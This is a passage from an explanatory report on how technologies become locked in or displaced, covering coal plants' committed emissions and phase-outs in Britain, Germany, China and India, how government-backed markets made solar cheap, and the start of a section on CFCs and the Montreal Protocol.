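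*Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) estimates how much carbon dioxide the world's power plants, factories, vehicles and buildings, as they stood in 2018, would emit over the rest of their lives. It assumes that a power plant lasts forty years and a car fifteen. Existing equipment would emit 658 billion tonnes, more than half of it from electricity, and the power plants then planned or under construction would add 188 billion. The remaining budget for a reasonable chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C was 420 to 580 billion tonnes. China accounted for 41% of the emissions from existing equipment, mainly because its plants were so new.

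The table below puts a plant of Ratcliffe's size and emissions in four places and gives it the average age of the local coal fleet in 2018. The last two columns replace the forty-year assumption with the average age at which coal plants closed in 2025, from Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026* (2026).

| | Average age in 2018 | Left to emit if it closes at 40 | Average age at closure, 2025 | Left to emit if it closes at that age |
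|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | 230 million tonnes | 27 | 126 million tonnes |
| India | 12 | 221 million tonnes | – | – |
| European Union | 33 | 57 million tonnes | 47 | 113 million tonnes |
| United States | 40 | 3 million tonnes | 50 | 83 million tonnes |

Under the standard assumption, the Chinese plant has about four times as much left to emit as the European one, but with the 2025 closure ages the two are nearly level. The true figure for China is probably in between. A country that built most of its plants after 2004 has hardly any fifty-year-old plants to close, so its average closure age is bound to be low for now and is weak evidence of when the rest will shut.

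The world total also depends heavily on the assumed lifetime. Tong and colleagues estimated that adding or subtracting five years would change the total by 70 to 100 billion tonnes, and it ranged from 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes across all the lifetimes and capacity factors they tried. *Forecasting coal power plant retirement ages and lock-in with random forest regression* (2023) tries to improve on the flat forty-year assumption by using machine learning to predict a closure date for each unit.

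Studies also disagree about what the total implies. *Current fossil fuel infrastructure does not yet commit us to 1.5°C warming* (Smith et al., 2019) counted even more committed emissions, 715 billion tonnes, but found a 64% chance of staying below 1.5°C if equipment closed at the end of its design life and was not replaced with more fossil fuel equipment. It also assumed deep cuts in other warming gases. The disagreement was mostly about how much more the world could emit and still stay below 1.5°C, and neither result left much room for new plants.

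That budget has since shrunk. *Three years of carbon budget left*, in National Sustainability News, reports a scientific update that estimates it at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026, while the Global Carbon Project estimates 170 billion. Even if the equipment in use in 2018 had emitted about 35 billion tonnes every year until the end of 2025, it would still have more than 400 billion tonnes left to emit. New plants add to that total. The world opened 97 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, the second-highest figure on record. On the assumptions used for Ratcliffe, those plants would emit about 15 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, over a tenth of the smaller budget.

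### How Britain got to zero

| Year | Coal's share of British electricity | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 65% | The industry was being sold to private owners |
| 2000 | 32% | Companies had built gas plants throughout the 1990s |
| 2012 | 39% | Gas had become expensive again |
| 2015 | 22% | Air-pollution limits and a carbon price were in force, and wind was growing |
| 2016 | 9% | A group of old plants had reached their legal closing date |
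| 2020 | 1.8% | Only a few plants remained |
| 2023 | About 1% | Only Ratcliffe was left by the end of the year |

The first reason Britain could close its coal plants was their age. It finished its last one, the second half of Drax in Yorkshire, in 1986. In January 2008 a local council approved a new plant at Kingsnorth in Kent, but in 2009 the government announced that it would allow no new coal plants unless they captured their carbon dioxide, and the developer abandoned the project in 2010. Germany and the United States were opening new coal plants at about that time, while Britain entered the 2010s with a fleet mostly forty years old or more.

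A 2001 European air-pollution directive then required coal plants to fit expensive equipment to clean their exhaust by 2008. An owner who refused could run the plant for only another 20,000 hours, a little over two years of continuous operation, and had to close it by the end of 2015. The equipment adds more to the cost of electricity from an old plant than from a young one, because the expense is spread over fewer years. For example, if it cost £300 million for a plant of Ratcliffe's size, it would add about £6.50 to the cost of each megawatt-hour if the plant had five years left, and about £1 if it had thirty. Many British owners chose to close, and Gandolfo, in *UK government policy ushers coal towards retirement*, attributes 8 gigawatts of closures to the directive. Ratcliffe had the equipment, which helps explain why it outlasted the others.

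Power companies already paid for their emissions through a European market, but the price had collapsed after the 2008 financial crisis. From 2013 the British government charged a top-up, known as the carbon price floor. Between 2012 and 2018 the total price rose from £6 to £32 a tonne. The increase added about £22 to the cost of a megawatt-hour from coal and about £10 to one from gas, which emits less than half as much. In many hours the £12 difference was enough to make gas plants cheaper to run than coal plants, so they supplied the grid first.

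The carbon price worked quickly because Britain already had spare gas plants. Companies had built them in the 1990s because gas was cheap, turbines had improved, and new owners wanted plants they could build fast. In a country without spare gas plants, a carbon price would have raised electricity bills for years before it closed many coal plants.

Wind took a growing share of the market, and demand fell as lighting and appliances became more efficient and some heavy industry moved abroad. Renewable output rose from about 50 to 110 million megawatt-hours between 2013 and 2018. Britain's contracts for offshore wind, which guarantee a price for each unit of electricity, date from a 2013 law, and the wind farms took years to build. An older scheme that obliged electricity suppliers to buy renewable power paid for much of the wind power that displaced coal before 2018.

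The end date came last. In November 2015, after coal's share of electricity had nearly halved in three years, the energy secretary, Amber Rudd, set a target of closing every coal plant by 2025. The government later moved the date to October 2024. An end date can persuade owners not to spend money on extending a plant's life, and Carbon Brief counts Britain's among the four main elements of the phase-out. But Gandolfo predicted in 2018 that the carbon price would close most plants before the deadline, and it did.

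### Dividing up the credit

These causes overlap. If a coal plant closes because of sulphur rules, a carbon price can no longer reduce its output, so adding up the effect of each policy on its own would count some of the reduction twice. Economists handle this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its causes.

Suppose a carbon price alone would cut emissions by 10 million tonnes, closing some plants alone would cut them by 12 million, and doing both would cut them by 15 million. If the price is counted first, it is credited with 10 million and the closures with the remaining 5 million. If the closures are counted first, they are credited with 12 million and the price with 3 million. The Shapley value is each policy's average credit over the two orders, which is 6.5 million tonnes for the price and 8.5 million for the closures, adding up to the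 full 15 million.

Green, in *Taxes, Subsidies or Regulation*, used this method on the British figures for 2012 to 2018.

| Change | Cut in yearly emissions |
|---|---|
| Coal capacity fell from 26 to 14 gigawatts, largely because of sulphur rules | 28 million tonnes |
| Wind capacity rose from 7 to 22 gigawatts | 20 million tonnes |
| The carbon price rose from £6 to £32 a tonne | 15 million tonnes |
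| Solar capacity rose from 1 to 13 gigawatts | 7 million tonnes |

Lower demand also contributed. Green and Staffell (2021) updated the analysis with one more year of data in *The contribution of taxes, subsidies and regulations to British electricity decarbonisation*, and found that each of the four main causes cut emissions by between 19 and 29 million tonnes in 2019. Emissions from British electricity had fallen by 66% since 2012, faster than in any other country. They concluded that no single policy caused the fall, and the ranges support this.

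But the method can only divide credit among things that changed during the period. It gives none to the gas plants of the 1990s or the decision not to build Kingsnorth, although the carbon price would have achieved far less without those gas plants and the closures would have been more expensive if Kingsnorth had been built. The effect of the sulphur rules, the largest entry in the table, also depended on the plants being old. The study therefore gives a fair account of what pushed coal out after 2012, but it is a poor guide to what the same policies would do to a fleet of new plants.

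Britain also kept paying its coal plants while trying to close them. From 2014 it held auctions in which power plants earned money for promising to be available, and Carbon Brief's *What next for UK capacity market after surprise EU ruling* reports that most of the contracts went to large old plants, including coal plants. Ratcliffe was due to close in 2022, but the government asked for two more years to protect energy supplies, according to BusinessGreen's *Closure of Ratcliffe-on-Soar coal power plant pushed back to 2024*. These payments and delays postponed the end of coal power by a few years at most. Infrastructural lock-in lasted longer in Britain than the other kinds, and plants from the 1960s were still running after the industry that mined their coal and the governments that wanted it had gone.

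Skill lock-in had ended first, as mining jobs disappeared. Britain had more than 700,000 coal miners in the 1950s and fewer than 50,000 by 1990. The historian Ewan Gibbs told Carbon Brief that the early losses were fairly gentle because factories were hiring. The closures that led to the 1984 strike were harsher, and many mining towns are still poor. When Rudd set an end date in 2015, there were few miners left to oppose it. The phase-out looks easy partly because mining towns had already gone through great hardship.

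### The cost of switching to gas

In the 1990s, Britain replaced coal power mainly with gas. Coal output fell by about half, from more than 200 million megawatt-hours a year to just over 100 million, while gas output rose from almost nothing to nearly 150 million. Each unit of electricity generated from gas instead of coal produced less than half the emissions. But each new gas plant is also long-lived and has its own committed emissions.

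An old coal plant of Ratcliffe's size with seven years left would emit about 57 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide. A new gas plant producing the same electricity would emit about 3.7 million tonnes a year, or 150 million over forty years, and would pass the old coal plant's total in its sixteenth year. Gas is clearly better than a new coal plant, which would emit 320 million tonnes. But it is worse than running the old plant for seven more years and then replacing it with wind or nuclear power, unless the gas plant closes early or runs much less. These figures leave out methane leaks from wells and pipelines, which would add to the warming caused by gas.

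Britain's switch from coal to gas after 2012 mostly avoided this problem because it used gas plants that companies had already paid for. Gas's share of generation also fell, from 46% in 2010 to 32% in 2023, as wind grew. The gas plants are still there, however, and the government plans to keep some as a reserve even after it reaches its target of clean power by 2030. Committed emissions can therefore shrink while the equipment and its owners remain.

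The Canadian province of Ontario is a clearer case of new lock-in. It has built or contracted more than 9,000 megawatts of gas plants since 2006, as it moved away from coal, and expects much of the equipment to last thirty years. World Resources Institute's *Breaking Carbon Lock-In through Innovation and Decline* describes how plant owners have pressed to keep gas in the province's long-term plans and how the workforce's experience is now in gas. Gas was an easy replacement because it suited Ontario's existing electricity market with few changes to the rules, and that is a large part of why it may be hard to remove.

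Planned gas plants around the world, some of them for AI data centres, would emit about 53 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, according to The Guardian's *US leads record global surge in gas-fired power driven by AI demands*. That is about 40% of the smaller estimate of the remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C.

### Germany pays for an end date

Germany opened new coal plants around 2010, and it still had mining unions, regions that depended on the industry, and mines for lignite, a soft, dirty coal burned near where it is dug. A 2020 law set a 2038 deadline for ending coal power. The energy company RWE later agreed to close its lignite plants in the Rhineland by 2030, the year that *Compensating affected parties necessary for rapid coal phase-out* (Nacke, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2024) lists as the country's pledge.

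By one estimate, Germany's coal compensation totals $66 billion, the largest programme identified anywhere. Per gigawatt, that is more than the cost of building a new coal plant, though most of it does not go to plant owners. Even so, some critics argue that the owners got more than their ageing plants were worth.

Nacke and colleagues compared 43 countries that had promised to end coal power. Every country with a large fleet and an ambitious promise had a compensation scheme, and the amounts averaged $37.50 for each tonne of carbon dioxide the promise would avoid. That is within the range of recent carbon prices in Europe, so a government can pay people to stop emitting at a price per tonne similar to what it would charge owners for emitting.

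The paper's title calls compensation "necessary", which slightly overstates its evidence. The paper shows that governments making big promises also pay, but they may pay because they are rich or because coal regions have many voters. Britain, which had old plants and few miners, does not appear among the countries that paid, and it closed its plants anyway. The claim is more convincing for places that still have a large coal workforce and recently built plants.

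Very little of the money goes directly to workers. Leaving out the international partnerships, which have not yet decided how to divide their funds, about 65% goes to regional development, 23% to companies that own mines and power plants, and 6% to unemployment support and retraining. A miner in eastern Germany may well gain from a new railway or research institute, but a 55-year-old who has always worked in the mine needs something different. The study adds up what governments promised but does not measure whether people found work, so it can't show which kind of spending helps them more.

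These schemes belong to a wider set of policies that try to make a technology decline instead of waiting for something better to displace it. The World Resources Institute article lists bans, carbon prices, an end to fossil fuel subsidies, new market rules, and fewer seats for coal companies on official advisory boards. Germany combined several of these with payments. In Germany, institutional lock-in has lasted longest. Wind and solar were growing fast well before 2020, but closing coal plants still required long negotiations with companies, unions and state governments over dates and money.

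Closure dates can also slip after they have been negotiated. About 70% of the coal units due to close worldwide in 2025 did not, according to Global Energy Monitor. In the European Union, most of the delays date from the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the United States, the federal government used emergency orders to keep five old coal plants open that year, and the country was the only major economy where coal generation rose. American coal plants are among the oldest in the world, so age alone isn't enough to make plants close.

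### China and India

China opened 78 gigawatts of coal power in 2025, the most in ten years, and developers proposed or revived a record 162 gigawatts more. Yet its coal plants produced 1.2% less electricity than the year before, because new wind and solar met almost all the growth in demand. The plants' average capacity factor fell from 56% to 52% that year. Global Energy Monitor expects it to fall to 42% if companies finish everything now permitted or under construction and clean power keeps meeting the growth in demand.

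A new plant running at 42% of capacity commits about a fifth less carbon dioxide than the same plant at 52%. Committed emissions are therefore an unreliable measure here, because they depend on an assumed rate of use that changes every year. They also don't explain why companies keep building. After power shortages in 2021 and 2022, China's provincial governments approved plants rapidly. Later studies blamed the shortages more on market rules and the grid than on a lack of plants. Coal plants now receive payments for being available, whether or not they run, which protects owners from the loss of sales. Most of the provinces that build the most coal plants also mine a lot of coal. Institutional lock-in is the strongest kind in China for now, but even if the rules change, most of the plants will have decades of operating life left.

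India's case looks more like ordinary dependence on equipment. Coal output fell by 2.9% in 2025, but wind and solar account for only about 44% of that fall, and mild weather and slow growth in demand explain the rest. According to Carbon Brief's *Coal power drops in China and India for first time*, clean generation grew by 71 million megawatt-hours, while demand had been growing by an average of 85 million a year. Unless clean power grows faster, coal will have to meet the rest of the growth in demand in a normal year. Between May and December the grid also could not take about 2.3 million megawatt-hours of solar power, partly because coal plants could not reduce their output far enough at midday. The lock-in is also institutional, because the government has told companies not to retire coal plants before 2030. But infrastructural lock-in is lasting longest in India, where batteries have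 only begun to replace coal in the evenings.

In May 2026 Global Energy Monitor saw India's low rate of construction, only 2.4 gigawatts of new starts in 2025, as a somewhat encouraging sign that developers expected coal plants to run less. But Hummer (2026), in *New data insights*, reported that work began on 21.6 gigawatts in India in the first half of 2026, as much as in the previous seven years combined. China started up 30 gigawatts of coal plants in the same six months. Worldwide, owners retired just 4.9 gigawatts, the lowest half-year total since the data began in 2015.

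Nacke and colleagues estimate that paying China and India at Germany's rate per tonne to close their coal plants in time for a 2°C limit would cost about $2.4 trillion, and for 1.5°C about $3.2 trillion. The yearly payments would roughly match all the development aid that rich countries give. Existing international deals are far smaller, and donors have committed about $25 billion of the $107 billion included in the study for Indonesia, Vietnam and South Africa. Indonesia's coal fleet grew by 7% in 2025, partly to power nickel and aluminium works not on the public grid.

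An owner who expects compensation also has a reason to build a plant, or at least to keep a weak one open until the money arrives. Nacke and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it. Chinese developers already do something related, known in China as "storming the peak", when they rush to start plants before the government's coal and carbon targets bring restrictions. A distant end date on its own could encourage the same rush.

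Britain avoided a rush to build coal plants before a deadline largely because it happened to stop new plants first, in 2009, and set an end date for coal later, in 2015. China's government called for "reasonable control" of coal capacity in April 2026. Officials permitted only 8.6 gigawatts of new plants in the first half of that year, while developers proposed 69 gigawatts. A firm limit on permits would be much cheaper than buying out the same plants in 2040.

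## Wind and solar: how guaranteed early markets made them cheap

The wind farms that replaced coal in Britain after 2012 were affordable partly because other governments had spent decades buying much more expensive ones. Solar panels fell further in price. Solar electricity cost about $300,000 per megawatt-hour in its first commercial use in 1957 and about $20 by around 2020, according to *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, Bistline's review of a book by the energy policy scholar Gregory Nemet.

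In Arthur's model, it seems almost impossible for solar to catch up with coal and gas, which had a lead of many decades. A buyer in 1975 would have needed an enormous payment to choose solar. Several governments made such payments in turn, for their own reasons and with little coordination. Solar is now the favourite example of people who think governments can help a better technology overtake an entrenched one, in AI as well as in energy, so it matters how much of the fall in cost the payments caused.

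### From the oil shock to Chinese factories

When Arab oil producers cut exports in 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled, and the US government started paying for research into alternatives. Solar cells already powered satellites, where cost hardly mattered. From 1975 until the mid-1980s the Jet Propulsion Laboratory bought panels for the government in batches, each to a stricter specification than the last. The purchases gave a few small companies a customer and a list of faults to fix. Then oil got cheaper, and the Reagan administration cut the solar research budget sharply.

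Denmark, which got about 90% of its energy from imported oil, put its effort into wind. Carpenters, blacksmiths and makers of farm machinery were already building small turbines. In 1978 the government opened a test station at Risø, its nuclear research laboratory, and from 1979 it refunded 30% of the price of a turbine, but only for models that Risø had approved. After storms sent some turbines spinning out of control, Risø's engineers insisted on a second, independent brake. Farmers could therefore trust an approved machine without knowing anything about aerodynamics. Many buyers were cooperatives of neighbours, and by the late 1990s more than 100,000 Danish households owned a share in a turbine.

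The United States and Germany paid large engineering companies to design giant turbines from scratch. Germany's Growian, a 3-megawatt machine, started up in 1983 and ran for only a few hundred hours. The typical Danish turbine was about fifty times smaller, and its makers enlarged it step by step. When California offered generous tax breaks in the early 1980s, Danish companies sold thousands of turbines there. After the tax breaks ran out in the mid-1980s, several of those companies went bankrupt.

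Japan's electronics firms kept solar cells in production through the 1980s by putting them into calculators. In 1994 the government began paying about half the cost of a rooftop system. It lowered the payment in steps as panels got cheaper and ended it in 2005, after about a quarter of a million homes had taken part.

Germany then created a much larger market with a law passed in 2000 that guaranteed solar owners a high price for their electricity. By the end of 2010, over 40% of the world's solar capacity was in Germany. Factories had previously made do with second-hand equipment from chip makers, but demand was now large enough that engineering firms began designing machines specifically for solar cells.

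Chinese manufacturers gained the most from German demand. Shi Zhengrong, who had studied solar cells in Sydney, founded Suntech in 2001 with money from the city of Wuxi, and sold most of its panels in Europe. Competitors followed, helped by cheap loans and land from local governments. When European demand faltered, China introduced a national feed-in tariff in 2011 and became the largest buyer as well as the largest producer.

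Nemet (2021), in *U.S. Policy for Clean Energy Innovation*, attributes cheap solar to a sequence of policies spread across five countries, and thinks other small products made by the million could become cheap the same way. Nuclear reactors are poor candidates because a company may build only a few in a decade.

### How a feed-in tariff works

A feed-in tariff is a guaranteed price for electricity fed into the grid. Germany introduced one in 1990 that tied the price to what ordinary customers paid. That was enough for wind in good locations but far too little for solar. A law passed in 2000 set a separate price for each technology, based on what it cost. The grid company had to connect the plant, take its electricity first, and pay the set price for 20 years.

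A household that put 4 kilowatts of panels on its roof in 2004 for €23,000 would produce about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a year. At that year's tariff of 57.4 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would earn about €2,070 a year and recover its money in eleven years. A neighbour who waited until 2005 would get 5% less per kilowatt-hour for the whole 20 years. The yearly cut gave buyers a reason to hurry, and manufacturers had to lower their prices to keep selling.

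The guarantee mattered as well as the price, because banks charge less interest when the law fixes the borrower's income. A solar plant costs almost nothing to run, so the price of its electricity depends heavily on the interest rate its owner pays. Repaying €23,000 over 20 years costs about 47 cents per kilowatt-hour at 4% interest and about 75 cents at 10%.

The law also let farmers and householders sell electricity without the consent of the big power companies. In 2001 the European Court of Justice rejected a claim by one of those companies that the earlier version of the law was illegal state aid. By then the country had thousands of owners with their own reason to defend the policy, so institutions that supported the tariff had started to form.

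The weakness of a feed-in tariff is that officials have to guess the right price. If the tariff is too low, developers don't build, and if it is too high, they rush to build and customers are committed to paying the high price for 20 years. Most governments have since moved larger plants to auctions, in which developers compete by bidding the lowest guaranteed price they will accept.

### The experience curve and the price of catching up

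Engineers have long noticed that the cost of many products falls by a roughly constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. The usual formula is

C(Q) = C₀ × (Q/Q₀)^(−b)

where C₀ is the unit cost when cumulative output is Q₀, and C(Q) is the cost when it has grown to Q. Doubling output multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% means that 2^(−b) is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. Solar modules, the finished panels, have followed a rate of about 20% since the 1970s, as Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, note.

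Suppose a new technology costs four times as much as its rival, whose cost stays constant. With a 20% learning rate, the new technology needs n doublings of cumulative production to match that cost, where 0.8ⁿ = 1/4. This gives n ≈ 6.2, so cumulative production must reach 2^6.2, or about 74, times its starting level.

The formula also gives the total extra cost of building the new technology until it costs the same as its rival, which is the sum of the cost differences for every gigawatt built up to that point. The last column shows this total, assuming that the world has built 1 gigawatt so far and that the rival costs €1 billion a gigawatt.

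| Learning rate | Doublings to break even | Cumulative output at that point | Extra cost along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 8.5 | 370 gigawatts | €109 billion |
| 20% | 6.2 | 74 gigawatts | €30 billion |
| 25% | 4.8 | 28 gigawatts | €14 billion |

At a 20% learning rate, buyers pay about 40% more in total than they would have paid for the rival, even though the first units cost 300% more. If the curve continues, the savings make up for the extra spending within two further doublings. But a small error in the learning rate changes the bill several-fold, and nobody knows a new technology's rate in advance. If the rival's cost halves meanwhile, the new technology needs 639 times its starting output to match it.

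Solar began with a wider cost gap than wind. In 2000, solar electricity cost Germans roughly ten times as much as electricity from a new coal plant. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, closing a tenfold gap takes nearly 1,300 times the starting output. World solar capacity grew from about one gigawatt in 2000 to more than two thousand by the end of 2024.

Costs do not always fall as production grows. American nuclear plants became more expensive as companies built more of them, and wind turbine prices rose for several years in the 2000s while sales were growing fast.

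### What made the panels cheaper

An experience curve shows how fast cost fell but not why. To explain the fall, Kavlak and colleagues wrote a solar panel's cost per watt as the sum of silicon, other materials, and factory costs such as labour and electricity. Each of these depends on measurable things, such as the thickness of the silicon wafer or the share of sunlight that the panel converts. They calculated that the cost, in 2015 dollars, fell from $29.07 a watt in 1980 to $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012.

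The causes of that fall multiply each other, so dividing it among them is difficult for the same reason as dividing up the credit for Britain's coal closures. Kavlak and colleagues handled this with logarithms. Panel efficiency, for example, rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, and the natural logarithm of 13/8 is 0.49. Efficiency affects every part of the cost, and a representative total cost for the period is about $12.30 a watt. Multiplying 0.49 by $12.30 gives about $6, which is 24% of the $25 fall.

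| What changed | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Share of fall, 1980–2001 | Share of fall, 2001–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel efficiency | 8% | 13% | 15.2% | 24% | 12% |
| Cost of glass, metal paste and other materials | – | – | – | 22% | 14% |
| Price of silicon per kilogram | $126 | $36 | $26 | 18% | 3% |
| Silicon used (wafer thickness, in thousandths of a millimetre) | 500 | 300 | 180 | 15% | 8% |
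| Wafer area, in square centimetres | 90 | 156 | 243 | 11% | 16% |
| Typical factory output per year, in megawatts | 1 | 13 | 1,000 | 8% | 36% |
| Share of products without faults | 75% | 86% | 95% | 7% | 7% |
| Other factory costs | – | – | – | −5% | 4% |

"Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules" attributes 59% of the fall in solar module costs between 1980 and 2012 to public and private research and development, 22% to larger factories and bulk buying, and only 7% to routine practice on the production line. "Learning by doing" is therefore a misleading name for most of the cost decline an experience curve records.

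Their best-known estimate is that policies which enlarged the market caused about 60% of the fall. They added the 22%, the 7%, and half of the 59%, assuming that companies did half of the research and did it because they expected buyers. If company research had achieved nothing, the figure would be about a third.

The calculation assumes that policy caused the market to grow. That is reasonable for the 2000s but less so for the 1980s, when many customers paid full price for panels to power remote telephone masts, boats and calculators.

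The dates also limit how much of the fall in cost can be credited to Germany, since about $25 of the $28 came before 2001. Cost fell about 9% a year in the 21 years to 2001, or sevenfold overall, and about 11% a year in the next eleven, or almost fourfold. Germany's law may have sped up the decline, but cost was already falling fast. The law's clearest effect was on factories, which grew from 13 megawatts to 1,000, a size companies build only when they expect large orders.

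The split between research and scale is also uncertain. In 2006, Nemet attributed 46% of the fall in cost between 1980 and 2001 to larger factories. For the same years, Kavlak and colleagues attributed 8% to larger factories, mostly because they assumed that larger factories do not make materials cheaper.

### Did the market make solar cheap, or the other way round?

Sales might have grown because costs fell for some other reason. The economist William Nordhaus has argued that data on cost and output alone cannot separate this effect from cost reductions caused by growing sales, and that estimated learning rates therefore tend to be too high.

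Suppose that solar panels get 10% cheaper every year because of general scientific progress, however many people buy them. Lower prices attract buyers, and cumulative output grows by 35% a year. Output then doubles every 2.3 years, and cost falls by 22% with each doubling. A researcher who plotted cost against output would find a learning rate of 22%, although output had no effect on cost. In this world, a government that paid for more panels would not make their cost fall any faster.

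American production in the Second World War offers a better test, because the government ordered tanks and aircraft without waiting for them to get cheap. François Lafond and two co-authors attributed about half of the fall in costs to accumulated production and half to a trend that would have lowered costs anyway. Weapons differ from solar panels, but the result suggests that neither production nor time alone explains falling costs. If half of solar's 20% learning rate came from output, support would still have lowered costs, but more slowly than the break-even table implies, and some of the fall would have happened without it.

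Until the mid-2000s, solar companies mostly used silicon that chip makers had rejected, and they adopted the chip industry's methods for growing crystals and slicing them into wafers. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that at most 23% of the fall in cost came from outside the solar industry. This figure overlaps with the 60% for policy because both include some of the gain from larger wafers. After about 2006, solar companies needed more silicon than chip makers did, the price jumped, and suppliers built new plants to serve the solar industry. By 2012, about 90% of purified silicon went into solar cells.

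In *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, the solar engineer Martin Green (2019) thinks this kind of explanation leaves out a "butterfly effect" of people and events that happened to coincide. He considers it essential, and thinks solar would probably still be expensive without it. Suntech fits this description. Its founder, Shi, trained in Green's laboratory, and a less receptive city government might have turned him away. Green's claim is hard to test, but it counts against treating the sequence as a recipe. Many governments funded solar research in the 1980s and did not get an industry.

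Policy is probably the main reason solar became cheap when it did. If solar had sold only to customers willing to pay full price, cumulative output might have grown by 15% a year, and a 74-fold increase would have taken about 31 years. At 40% a year, it takes 13. The 15% is a guess, but any plausible rate would put cheap solar well after the 2010s.

### What it cost, and who paid

German electricity customers paid for the tariffs through a surcharge on their bills. It fell from 6.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2021 to 3.723 cents in 2022, according to the German energy regulator's notice, *Renewable energy surcharge for 2022 set at 3.723 ct/kWh* (Bundesnetzagentur, 2021). A household using 3,500 kilowatt-hours paid about €228 in 2021, before tax. Energy-intensive factories got large discounts, which raised the surcharge for everyone else. Households with savings and a suitable roof collected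 the tariff, while most tenants only paid the surcharge.

The German government cut the surcharge to zero from July 2022, but the contracts continued and taxpayers now cover them (German Federal Government, *Relief for electricity consumers*, 2022). Most of the cost comes from old panels. Solar owners still received an average of 23.6 cents in 2022, while new installations got 5.9 cents, according to Clean Energy Wire. Owners who signed up in 2010 will collect their tariff until 2030.

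Germany bought solar panels when they were expensive, which helped make them cheaper for everyone. Its own manufacturers fared badly, and Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, went bankrupt in 2012. Liebowitz and Margolis's far-sighted investor could not have replaced the German government, because nobody could charge the rest of the world for making panels cheaper.

The early markets may also have kept some technologies from being developed. ITIF (2020), a report by a Washington think tank, argues that China's surge in ordinary silicon panels delayed or prevented better and cheaper designs. Rivals that use other materials did struggle once silicon became so cheap, which is an example of Arthur's mechanism. But silicon cells have kept improving, and the lost alternatives are as hard to evaluate as the reactors nobody built.

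### When governments cut the support

Spain's government misjudged how much solar construction a guaranteed price would attract. In 2007 it offered solar plants up to 44 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a target of about 400 megawatts by 2010. Developers built more than 2,500 megawatts in 2008 alone. The government cut the tariff and capped new projects that autumn, and construction almost stopped the next year. From 2010 it also reduced payments to existing plants, and in 2013 it replaced the tariff with a formula for a "reasonable" return. Investors brought dozens of international claims against Spain.

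Large-scale solar building did not resume in Spain until about 2019, when solar had become cheap enough to need little support. Solar supplied about 17% of the country's electricity in 2024. Spain lost a decade, but factories elsewhere kept lowering prices because Germany, Italy, Japan and then China were still buying. Support from several governments protected the industry, since they were unlikely to all withdraw it in the same year.

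The United States reversed its policy on wind and solar in 2025. Congress ended tax credits for them early, and the administration suspended leasing for offshore wind and restricted permits on federal land. In response, the International Energy Agency (IEA) cut its forecast of American renewable growth to 2030 by almost 50% (IEA, *Renewables’ global growth, driven by solar PV, remains strong amid rising headwinds*, 2025). It cut the forecast for wind by almost 60% and for solar by almost 40% (IEA, *Renewable electricity*, 2025).

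A year later the agency raised its American forecast by about 40%. Kizhakedath (2026), in *US Renewable Energy Market to Add 314 GW by 2031*, attributes the rise to demand from data centres, shortages of gas turbines, and developers hurrying to finance projects while they still qualify for credits. After the earlier 50% cut, this leaves the forecast at roughly 70% of its level before the reversal, although the periods differ by a year. The agency expects growth to slow as the credits run out, and solar to make up almost 90% of what companies build. American wind has therefore suffered much more than solar, though solar has held up partly because developers are rushing to meet the credit deadline.

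China also moved from fixed prices to auctions in 2025. Kizhakedath (2026), in *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*, reports a 55% fall in its solar installations. China is by far the largest market, so this is a more serious test than Spain was. Industrial Info Resources' *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* still gives a forecast of 4,770 gigawatts of new renewable capacity worldwide between 2026 and 2031, 57% more than in the previous six years. About three quarters of it is solar. The IEA attributes solar's appeal to low costs combined with "robust policy support", according to Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*. The agency therefore does not yet expect low prices alone to sustain the growth.

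### How much of the world's energy this is

Solar supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 and wind 8.4% (Energy Institute 2026, *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*). Solar's output has grown more than tenfold since 2015, and its growth in 2025 met three quarters of that year's rise in electricity demand (Ember 2026, *Global Electricity Review 2026*). Solar's share of the world's electricity passed 10% in the first half of 2026 (Sánchez Molina 2026, *Battery boom brings round-the-clock solar closer, Ember says*).

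Wind and solar supply a much smaller share of all energy than of electricity, because most cars, furnaces and boilers do not run on electricity. They produced about 20 exajoules in 2025 out of a total of just over 600, or roughly 3%. Fossil fuels supplied 86%.

That comparison is somewhat unfair to wind and solar because it counts all the energy in a tonne of coal but only the electricity that leaves a wind turbine. About two thirds of the energy in fossil fuels is lost as waste heat, as Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. Counting the fuel that power plants would have burned to make the same electricity raises the share to 7% or 8%.

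Solar also faces a limit that Arthur's model leaves out. Panels in one region all produce at midday, so each new panel sells into a more crowded market. Batteries can move the electricity to the evening, and Ember reports that their cost fell by 45% in 2025. The world installed enough batteries that year to shift 14% of the new solar output to other hours.

Coal, oil and gas use all reached record highs in 2025, even though wind and solar are now often the cheapest thing to build.

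## CFCs: how a treaty moved producers to other chemicals

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty signed in 1987, limited CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. At the time, their makers still lacked replacements for several of the main uses, and most of the work on replacements came afterwards. With solar power, governments instead made the alternative cheaper and mostly left the old fuels alone.

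CFCs are not an energy technology, but their history is an unusually clear test of what a rule can do. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated production, so one can see which resisted, which changed sides and when. The treaty also largely achieved its first aim. Countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-destroying substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

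### Safe, cheap and everywhere

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia and other gases that could poison people or catch fire. In 1928 chemists working for General Motors found a safer coolant among the chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which contain only carbon, chlorine and fluorine. CFCs were cheap and did not burn, corrode metal or poison people. Manufacturers later used them to propel the contents of spray cans, blow the bubbles in insulating foam and clean circuit boards.

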